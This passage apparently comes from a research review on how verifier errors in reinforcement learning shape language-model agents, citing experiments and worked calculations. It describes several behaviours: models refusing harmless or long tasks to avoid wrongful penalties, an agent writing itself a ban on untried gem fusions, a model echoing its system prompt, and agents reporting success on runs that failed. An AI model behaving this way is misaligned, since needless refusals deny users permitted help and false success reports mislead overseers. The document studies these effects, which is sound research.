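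An outcome reward doesn't always prevent inaction. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated attacker that earned points for taking over computers in a network. An agent trained with a penalty of 1 for every invalid action scored 0. One trained without the penalty scored 283, and one that received exactly 0 for invalid actions scored 359. The penalised agent never used the "connect" action, which it needed to move through the network, because most combinations of port, computer and password are invalid. An untrained agent is very unlikely to succeed at such an action, so it learns to avoid the action before it can learn to perform it well.

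A rule engine can also precisely enforce a rule that has little to do with the task. Li and Shi applied general rules to a customer service agent for a simulated airline. One was "confirm before calling", where a call is an operation such as changing a booking. The agent soon stopped making the risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures prevented this, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. These rules excluded forbidden changes but didn't specify which change a customer wanted.

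Li and Shi also trained agents on the verdicts of a noisy verifier, a copy of the model that judged its own actions. In the simulated airline, this judge identified failed attempts better than fixed rules did, but the agent trained on its verdicts earned zero reward, while one trained on the outcome alone reached 0.50. On another customer-service task, the judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training with the judge led to an average of 0.94 violations per episode and zero success, compared with 0.38 violations and 0.33 success with the exact rules. Training with a frozen copy of the judge gave equally poor results, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false flags rather than to changes in the judge during training.

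The evidence that a 6% error rate is enough to stop learning is thin. The 6% is a share of flags, not α. There were only three runs, and a mean success of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. A more direct test would reverse a known share of the exact rule engine's verdicts at random.

### Penalties that add up

Several small penalties can have the same effect as one large one. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) to write social media posts about news articles. Good posts typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. Separate checks deducted 0.2–0.3 for echoing the prompt, 0.15–0.2 for repetition, 0.1 for a lack of variety, and 0.2 each for suspicious patterns and empty responses. The total could outweigh the reward for a good post, and the model switched to text that seemed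 safe. It first echoed its prompts and eventually reproduced the system prompt, the standing instructions that came with every task.

The model echoed its system prompt even though one of the penalties was for echoing, so either the check must have missed some of the copying or echoing was penalised less than the alternatives. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and reworded the instructions. They now recommend that the combined penalties never exceed half of a typical reward. They give inconsistent figures for the total penalty, with −0.85 as the original maximum in one place and as the reduced level, down from −2.8, in another. They were debugging and ran no controlled comparison, so their account can't establish how much of the echoing came from the penalties. The same system prompt had also appeared repeatedly in training, which made it easy to learn.

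Adding more checks increases the rate of wrongful penalties as well as their size. If each of five independent checks wrongly penalises 5% of good outputs, about 23% of good outputs receive at least one penalty. For λ = 3, this rate is close to the point at which the agent stops answering.

The same thing happens over a long task. Suppose the coding agent's monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless commands and deducts half a point each time. A correct patch that takes 50 commands earns 1 − 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. One that takes 200 commands earns nothing on average, and a longer one loses points even if the agent makes no mistakes. If refusing scores 0, the agent scores best by refusing the longest tasks, which may be the ones where its help is most useful.

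### Refusing harmless requests

During safety training, a model can also avoid penalties by refusing requests, because a refusal can't contain a harmful answer. If the grader sometimes mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, refusing becomes more attractive. The abstention rule suggests that the model might then refuse more harmless requests, but there doesn't seem to be a published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how many a model refuses after training against a safety grader with a known error rate.

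Suppose a helpful answer scores 1, a flagged answer scores −3 and a refusal scores 0. The grader wrongly flags 2% of answers to harmless requests. If these errors are random, the model should answer any request it is confident is harmless, because answering scores 0.98 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.92 on average. Now suppose the errors are concentrated in the 5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a server. The grader wrongly flags 30% of the answers to these and 0.5% of the rest, which is still about 2% overall. Answering a dangerous-sounding request now scores 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so the model scores higher by refusing all of them, and it refuses 5% of harmless requests even though the grader is wrong about only 2%.

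An experimenter could test this by training copies of one model against graders with the same average α, some with random errors and others with errors concentrated on alarming words. The experimenter would then count each copy's refusals on a separate set of harmless requests.

A penalty for unnecessary refusals would counteract the effect, and *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests something similar for abstention. If the penalty for refusing a harmless request is 1, the model in the example scores higher by answering the dangerous-sounding ones (−0.2 rather than −1). But the designer then needs a second verifier to decide which requests were harmless, and a grader that reacts to alarming words in an answer may well react to them in the request too.

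## How a few wrongful penalties become lasting avoidance

Most agents don't know their verifier's error rates, so they have to judge whether an action is worth taking from the penalties they have received so far. A few wrongful penalties early on can make an agent permanently avoid an acceptable action. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

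A learner that wrongly thinks an action is bad avoids it and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake, whereas a learner that wrongly thinks an action is good repeats it and is corrected by the next few results. Denrell and March show that this makes learners biased against risky and unfamiliar options, so a learner can look risk-averse without disliking risk. If a coding agent stops deleting folders because a monitor wrongly flagged it for deleting its own temporary folder, the agent never finds out that the monitor would have passed most of the later deletions.

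### A running-total example

The figures in this part are original calculations rather than published results. In this example, an action is always acceptable, but the verifier penalises it 20% of the time. The action earns 1 when accepted and −2 when penalised, so it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. Doing nothing earns 0, so an agent that knew these figures would always act. An agent that doesn't know them keeps a running total of its rewards from the action and permanently stops taking it once the total falls below zero.

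The calculation is simpler with a penalty of −1. Let h be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its present level. There is a 20% chance that this happens on the next attempt. Otherwise the total rises by one point, and it must then fall by one point twice, which has probability h × h. So

$$h = 0.2 + 0.8h^2$$

The solutions are h = 1 and h = 0.25. The total rises by 0.6 per attempt on average, so a fall is not certain and h must be 0.25. This means one learner in four abandons an action that is always acceptable.

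With a penalty of −2, a longer version of the same argument shows that half of all learners eventually give up, and 36% of all learners do so within two attempts. For a penalty of −f, where f is any whole number, the probability of eventually giving up is αf/(1 − α) if the action is worth taking on average. At f = 3, the action still earns 0.2 on average, but three in four learners abandon it.

If the rewards are the same but the verifier misses a faulty action 20% of the time, 96% of learners have dropped the action after two attempts, and all of them drop it eventually. When the verifier misses the fault on the first attempt, the learner forms a favourable estimate of the action, so it tries again and soon receives a penalty.

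Patience reduces wrongful abandonment. Denrell and March find that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered, but that the learner then persists longer with bad options. The example shows the same trade-off with a penalty of −2:

| Learner stops when its total falls below | Learners that abandon the acceptable action | Average attempts at the faulty action |
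|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.3 |
| −3 | 15% | 3.0 |
| −5 | 6% | 4.5 |

### When a bad impression only reduces sampling

Few learners give up an action completely after a bad start, but Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if they only try it less often. In one example, an action's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples the action twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Its final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

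This happens even though the learner averages everything it has seen. If its first two results average +1, it takes ten more samples, which bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it takes only one more sample, and the expected final average is −2/3.

The bias increases with the spread of the payoffs. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the average estimate is −0.705. A larger penalty widens the spread, so occasional wrongful penalties should mislead the learner more, as well as reduce its payoff more. The bias fades only if the learner keeps sampling.

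More careful reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. In Denrell's two examples, between 53% and 58% of Bayesian learners still underestimate the option, even though they give small samples less weight. Those who underestimate it are less confident in their views, and the higher estimates of those who overestimate it make the learners' beliefs right on average.

Denrell cites evidence of the effect in people, who tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are. It can also occur in online reviews, because buyers avoid products with bad reviews, so those products attract few new reviews that might correct the old ones.

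### Training on an agent's own attempts

Most RLVR methods train a model on its own recent attempts, so they can directly reinforce only the behaviour that appears there. A behaviour that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts appears in about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts. If wrongful penalties helped to make it rare, the verifier has few chances to accept it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a type of solution becomes rare, its expected contribution to training approaches zero. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same self-reinforcing loop.

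A behaviour can disappear this way without any verifier errors. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model that chose among 300 possible responses, including two types of correct response that earned the same reward. Chance differences in sampling gradually favoured one type. In 832 of 900 runs, the other became so rare that a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. It recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

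Language models also lose correct ways of solving problems during training. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark of problems with several right answers or methods, and a program that identifies which one a model has used. Training a 3-billion-parameter model reduced the variety of its correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

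Both experiments used exact verdicts, so they don't measure how much wrongful penalties add. But a penalty directly lowers the probability of the behaviour, and a behaviour penalised by mistake would probably have the same trouble recovering.

This matters when developers repair a verifier during training, as the developers of Avalon-M1 did 305 times. A repaired verifier can reward a behaviour only if the model still produces it. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a similar case by training models for one goal and then another. Training on maths raised the models' average success rate at following instructions but reduced the number of prompts on which they succeeded at least once in repeated attempts. Later training on instructions would have nothing to reinforce on the prompts where every attempt now failed.

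The loss may not always be permanent. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues from theory and a toy example that longer training may eventually reach rare actions again, once the common ones have stopped changing. A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so recovery is possible in principle, but the simulation suggests it would usually be slow.

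### One failure becomes a written rule

Agents can also learn without further training by keeping notes from one task to the next. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, GemForge, players combine ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems.

One Claude Opus 5 agent used a method that rewrites its instructions after each game. It had tried only one gem fusion, jade with opal, which produced worthless slag. Its instructions for the fifth game included a ban on all fusions of second- or third-tier gems, which ruled out combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. Another Opus 5 agent stopped combining third-tier gems after a failed fusion and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

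These cases show how a ban can arise, but not how often. The jade-and-opal failure was genuine, so the agent's mistake was to generalise from it. If the failure had been a wrongful penalty, the ban would have covered one more good option.

Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest keeping the original records so that an agent can revise its conclusions. The overall scores only partly support this. The model Kimi K3 learned better from complete histories than with any of the methods that condensed them, but with Claude Opus 5, the method that produced the GemForge ban had the highest average and peak scores.

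*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often a chance failure misleads an agent. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one of which had a clearly better record over at least 180 runs. In some cases the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record, and chose a tool for the next run. Averaged over 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

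Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. After one, models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The asymmetry resembles the hot stove effect but can't come from a lack of evidence, because every model saw the full record. Nakayashiki suggests the instructions for writing lessons may be responsible, since after a failure the model had to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and allowing the model to recommend no change, cut the rate from 11.6% to 3.1%.

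Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model might reasonably suspect that the better tool had broken. The experiment covered only one choice after each lesson, so it shows how avoidance can start but not whether it lasts.

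Mistaken good impressions can also last if the agent never learns that it has failed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task with a tool, then changed how the tool worked without producing an error message. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with the outdated experience succeeded on 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. Nearly all the failed runs ended with the agent reporting success. A verifier that often misses faults would leave an agent in much the same position, so correcting mistaken good impressions in the usual way depends on a reasonably low β.

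### What counteracts the effect

Designers can use **forced exploration**, which requires an agent to retry actions it has dropped. If a learner in the running-total example gave up with a total of −2 and now retries the action once every 20 tasks, it needs five retries on average, or about 100 tasks, to bring the total back to zero. If the action is the faulty one, the retries lose only 0.07 points per task. That loss would be too high if a single failure could delete a customer's database, so retries of dangerous actions belong in a sandbox.

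Language models may not explore enough without such a rule. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that when models chose repeatedly between options, their early preferences tended to persist because new evidence had little influence. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark in which models deploy designs and learn from the results, biased early observations led to choices that produced more biased data. Requiring balanced sampling raised survival rates by 8.7% for models working as agents and 7.2% for models that were only prompted. This result is direct evidence that better sampling helps language models, although the bias did not come from wrongful penalties.

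In training, a designer can insert the missing behaviour into the model's attempts, as Li and Shi did with a scripted demonstration of reading the access-control file. *MInTRL* (2026) shows mathematically that a few inserted corrections can expose correct answers that are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. However, the model may not learn reliably from these answers if it is currently too unlikely to produce them.

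Another approach, called replay, is to store good solutions and keep training on them after the model has stopped producing them. Li, Galhotra and Cardie stored correct solutions from the original model and replayed those that the model had become less likely to produce. With replay, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved on average 46.9% of maths problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 45.4% under ordinary GRPO. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each type of solution and replayed them equally often. On their benchmark, a model of the same size solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than it did under a variant of GRPO without replay, and its solutions were more varied. Part of that gain came from a different training objective, but adding replay to the GRPO variant also produced large improvements.

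Both teams tested replay on models of at most 3 billion parameters. Their stores also contain only solutions that have passed the verifier. If the verifier rejects correct solutions at random with probability α = 0.2, a correct solution that appears three times has a 99% chance of passing at least once. But if the verifier always rejects that form of solution, replay can't preserve it.

Several agents can pool their results before any of them drops an action. In the running-total example, a single learner has a negative total after its first attempt 20% of the time. If learners make one attempt each and add up their results, the total is negative 12% of the time with ten learners and 2.6% of the time with 30. Pooling helps much less when errors are systematic, because the verifier penalises every learner for the same thing.

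Direct tests with language-model agents seem to be lacking. However, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining answers from two models covers more correct solutions than either model alone, because different models settle on different solutions. Agents would probably do better to share results than conclusions, because a shared note that bans an action could stop other agents from ever trying it.

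Deleting records of old failures can improve an agent's performance. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) inserted records of failed actions into an agent's history while keeping its situation and remaining number of actions the same. This lowered the agent's success rate by 1.9–3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length did, and deleting existing failures raised it. They did not test whether the agent returned to actions it had wrongly abandoned. Deletion also removes the record of deserved penalties, so an agent may repeat real mistakes.

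## What random verifier errors do to training

Two or three wrongful penalties can permanently mislead an agent that learns from only a handful of results. Training uses many thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes can average out. How much they average out depends on how the training method turns verdicts into updates.

### One mistake in a group of eight

Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets seven right. The checker wrongly rejects one of the seven, so it accepts six answers and rejects two. The mean reward is then 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

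| Answers | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Six correct answers, accepted | +0.38 | +0.58 |
| One correct answer, wrongly rejected | +0.38 | −1.73 |
| One wrong answer, rejected | −2.65 | −1.73 |

The update pushes the model away from the rejected correct answer three times as hard as it pushes towards any of the accepted ones. It also pushes the model away from the wrong answer less than it should.

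A wrongful rejection carries the largest penalty when the model is usually right. If only two of the eight answers were correct and the checker rejected one of them, that answer would get −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. The other correct answer would get +2.65.

Missed faults, by contrast, do more harm when few answers are correct. If one answer is correct and the checker accepts it along with one of the seven wrong ones, both get +1.73. In the original group, where seven answers are correct, accepting the wrong one as well would make all eight rewards equal, and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

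### The average push

Rad and colleagues work out what happens on average over many groups. Let b be the probability that the model's answer is bad. Good answers pass at rate 1 − α and bad ones at rate β, so the share of all answers that pass is

$$q = (1-b)(1-\alpha) + b\beta = 1 - \alpha - Jb$$

Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, an accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − q)/σ and a rejected one gets −q/σ. The average for a good answer is therefore

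$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-q) - \alpha q}{\sigma} = \frac{1-\alpha-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jb}{\sigma}$$

and the average for a bad answer is

$$\frac{\beta(1-q) - (1-\beta)q}{\sigma} = \frac{\beta-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-b)}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves a gap of J/σ between good and bad answers.

The group of eight provides a check. The checker accepted six of the seven correct answers and rejected the wrong one, so within that group J was 0.857, and J/σ is 0.857/0.433 = 1.98. The seven correct answers average +0.25 and the wrong one has −1.73, so the gap between them is also 1.98. With correct verdicts, the gap would have been 3.02.

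Since σ is positive, the sign of J decides which way the model moves:

- If J is positive, good answers get higher advantages on average and bad answers become rarer.
- If J is zero, the average push is zero. Single updates still move the model, but in directions that depend on chance, so it drifts.
- If J is negative, bad answers get the higher advantages, and training makes the model worse.

The same J appears in the condition for deterrence, f > g/J, because both calculations depend on how much more often the verifier penalises bad behaviour than good. A designer who announces fines can make up for a low J with a larger fine. But scaling up the rewards has no effect under GRPO, because dividing by σ cancels the change. For example, a test suite that awards 100 points for a pass trains the model the same way as one that awards 1 point.

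### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for how the share of bad answers changes during training. With small updates and a learning rate η, the simplest version is

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

The last factor is small when b is close to 0 or 1, so training is slow on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. If the model never solves a problem, b stays at 1 because there is no good answer to reinforce.

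For any other starting point and any positive J, b falls towards zero. This is the basis of the paper's main prediction, which is that random errors change how long training takes but not where it ends ("rate, not fate"). Rad and colleagues say that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

The prediction for the end of training is less favourable to verifiers that reject good answers. When nearly every answer is good and the verifier never rejects a good one, rejections are rare, so σ is small and the occasional bad answer gets an extremely low advantage. Wrongful rejections keep σ from shrinking, which weakens the push against the few remaining bad answers. Their share then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². Cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes ten times the total training time, instead of about 3.2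 times. If the verifier only misses faults, the share still falls as 1/t².

This contrast assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, the lowest possible advantage is −2.65 even if every verdict is correct, so b eventually falls as 1/t with or without wrongful rejections. In an original calculation for that stage, a bad answer's average advantage is −2.65 with a perfect verifier and −2.10 with α = 0.1, so wrongful rejections at that rate would lengthen the stage by only about a quarter.

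A more serious exception concerns the KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training with this penalty stops where the pull back towards the starting model balances the push from the rewards. A lower J weakens the push, so the model settles at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the same for a version of GRPO that finds the best possible update in each round. If b₀ is the starting share of bad answers and k is the strength of the KL penalty, the odds of a bad answer after each round are

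$$\frac{b_{\text{next}}}{1-b_{\text{next}}} = \frac{b_0}{1-b_0}\; e^{-J/(k\sigma)}$$

where σ comes from the previous round. Suppose the model starts with half its answers bad and k = 1. With a perfect verifier, repeating this calculation brings b almost to zero. With α = β = 0.2, b settles at about 0.22, so accuracy stays at 78% however long training goes on.

### Experiments with random flips

To test their theory, Rad and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They reversed the test suite's verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run, groups of eight and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

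| α | β | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning, drift and reversal appear where the theory predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training system cut off and scored as 0. That would add wrongful rejections and lower J further.

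The noisy runs with positive J were behind the clean run when training stopped after 1,410 updates. This fits slower learning, but training was too short to show whether they would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

In the two settings with J = 0.3, missed faults did more damage than wrongful rejections. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their result about the last stretch, but that result implies the opposite order, since only wrongful rejections slow the last stretch. In any case, a model that solves a fifth of its problems is far from the last stretch.

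Their formula for σ explains this better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 with the wrongful rejections and 0.68 with the missed faults. Most answers are bad at first, so a verifier that misses 70% of faults passes many bad ones, and a pass is weak evidence of quality. A verifier that never misses a fault passes very few answers, but all of them are good. According to the formula, the two settings are equal when the model is right half the time, and above that accuracy wrongful rejections do more harm.

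By contrast, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found that wrongful rejections lowered accuracy faster than missed faults did. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Wrongful rejections may have done more harm because small models can get well over half of GSM8K right.

The same study tested whether more computation makes up for a noisy verifier. The gap in accuracy persisted as the number of answers per problem (the group size) rose, and each increase helped much less than the last. This counts against the idea that larger groups can compensate for noise. It is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate", because a larger group gives a more precise estimate of the average push without making it much stronger. A direct test would hold the group size fixed and train for many more updates.

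#### Flipping whole groups or single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and measured the average share of unit tests its programs passed. In the main experiment, the verifier reversed every test result for all the answers in a group with probability p, with a fresh draw each time the problem came up. Without noise, the model scored 0.890. With p up to 0.20, scores were within 1 point (0.01) of that, and at p = 0.30 they were about 2 points below it. At p = 0.40, performance dropped substantially.

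These estimates are imprecise, with only 90 validation problems and a 95% interval at p = 0.20 that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Programs submitted without a proper code block also scored −0.25, and the experimenters never reversed that penalty. The model could therefore learn to format its answers correctly even when the verdicts were otherwise useless.

Reversing results for single answers did more harm at the same rate. The table gives the best validation score in each run with 10% noise:

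| What the verifier reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but a difference in this direction makes sense. Reversing a whole group negates every advantage and leaves the spread of rewards, σ, unchanged. The average advantage is then 1 − 2p times the correct one, and this factor equals J because α = β = p. Reversing single answers also multiplies the signal by J, but it usually increases σ, which shrinks the advantages further. For a model that is right 90% of the time, with pass-or-fail rewards and 10% noise, the advantage gap between right and wrong answers falls from 3.33 to 2.67 if whole groups flip and to 2.08 if single answers do.

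Real verifier errors also cluster within groups, as Xin found with answer checkers, but they aren't much like these whole-group flips. A checker that rejects a whole group of correct answers gives them all the same reward instead of reversing their rewards. It also repeats the mistake the next time the problem comes up, whereas random flips are redrawn, so the model usually gets correct verdicts on its next attempt.

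In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a chosen share of maths questions and trained with PPO. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions reversed, and reached 75.85% with correct rewards. The reversals lowered the final score by less than four points, even though J was only 0.2. The starting score below 5% suggests that some of the gain came from learning to format answers so the checker could read them. With half the questions reversed, J was zero and the model didn't learn.

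Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same study. It collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, although J was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

#### Large losses on a fixed budget

El Mansouri and colleagues reversed verdicts on single answers and found much larger losses for some models. Most of their runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so random errors multiply the average push from the rewards by exactly J. J = 0.3 therefore has the same average effect as cutting the rewards to 30% of their size. The table gives final accuracy, measured with correct verdicts. J = 0.7 means α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and J = 0.3 means α = 0.4 and β = 0.3. MATH is a set of competition problems.

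| Model and problems | Correct verdicts | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The largest loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B with J = 0.1.

These results are compatible with "rate, not fate", because the runs didn't meet its conditions. Each run had a fixed number of passes through the data, so models that learned more slowly had learned less by the end, and a KL penalty kept the models near their starting points. Gupta and Joshi point out that the main runs also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

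But developers train on fixed budgets, often with a KL penalty, so the lower accuracy matters to them even if unlimited training would have removed it.

J also leaves much unexplained. On the same problems and with the same error rates (J = 0.3), Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none of its score, while Qwen3-4B lost more than half.

#### Errors from real verifiers

Studies of naturally occurring errors are consistent with moderate losses, provided the model can't exploit the errors. Gupta and Joshi report that a model in Xu and colleagues' experiments scored 51.82 when trained on an ordinary checker's verdicts and 54.46 when a second model corrected the wrongful rejections. The uncorrected errors slowed early learning and lowered the final score. In Zhang's study, leaky test suites raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed the held-out test score by only 0.20, and the model didn't learn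 to rely on the leaks over 800 updates.

However, the damage can extend beyond the task. In another experiment in the survey, by Cai and colleagues, training on uncorrected noisy verdicts about maths lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a separate science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key affects training differently from a random flip because it repeats the same error each time the problem comes up. If the key lists 12 when the answer is 15, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts every 12. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied an especially difficult case, in which the wrong entries were answers the model itself had given.

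Zhu and Kang started from a data set that Shao and colleagues had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked wrong. Shao and colleagues had found that training on these answers as labels brought the model's MATH-500 score within 5 points of its score with correct labels. Zhu and Kang rechecked the labels and found that at least 16.4% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to match two forms of the same answer.

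After removing these, they had 12,769 problems with wrong labels and trained the same model on them with GRPO. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, it was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points lower with 100%. The model's answers also became shorter.

The training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, so it did not reveal the problem. It was higher because the wrong labels matched answers the model was already inclined to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model's existing mistakes and the model explores fewer alternatives.

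With every label wrong, α is 1 on every problem, so J can't be positive. Rad and colleagues' equation treats each problem separately and predicts that accuracy should collapse wherever the model sometimes gives the answer in the key. Yet after training, the model was slightly more accurate on its first attempt but solved fewer problems when allowed several. It probably learned something that carried over between problems, such as how to present an answer, while the wrong labels differed from problem to problem. In support of this, rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required box worked as well or better.

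Labels unrelated to the problem did more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the key with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7–27.8 points below the untrained model's. Hardly any answer matches such a label, so J is close to zero and the theory predicts aimless drift. One possible reason for the damage is that chance matches carry great weight. A single match in a group of sixteen answers gets an advantage of +3.87.

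Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors made by people. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a data set of questions for models to translate into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Training on the corrected tasks instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7–12.1 points across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters.

#### Which disagreements remain

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent conflict between *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* disappears once the kinds of noise are separated. Plesner's and Lv's teams used random flips, which still push training in the right direction on average as long as J is positive. A wrong label pushes in the same wrong direction every time, so more training doesn't average it out.

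Zhu and Kang also object that the random flips in Lv and colleagues' experiment are unrealistic, because the usual rule-based checkers always give the same verdict on the same answer. This is a fair point about answer checkers and wrong labels, but random flips may be a better model of AI judges whose verdicts vary from one reading to the next, or of sandboxes that time out when a server is busy.

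The model itself seems to matter in some cases. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, and El Mansouri and colleagues' models differed greatly at the same J. Separating the kinds of noise doesn't explain these differences, and no current theory explains how the model contributes to them.

### Gains from random rewards

In the same work, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because random rewards have J = 0, so on average the model should learn nothing from them.

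Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues argue that clipping doesn't treat all answers evenly and strengthens habits the model already has. This model had a useful one, which was to reason about maths problems by writing code.
- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might help a model to recall answers it has already seen. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
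- **Model strength.** A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. It finds gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family as well, and attributes them to how capable the model was to begin with.

The experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't settle the matter. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Random rewards therefore probably didn't teach the model much new mathematics.

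The dispute casts some doubt on the evidence that training tolerates noise, because much of that evidence comes from the same family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters. If a Qwen model can improve by 21 points with no information from the verifier, a good score under heavy noise doesn't show that it learned anything from the noisy verdicts. Comparing the noisy run with one that uses random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the verdicts.

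## How agents learn to exploit verifier errors

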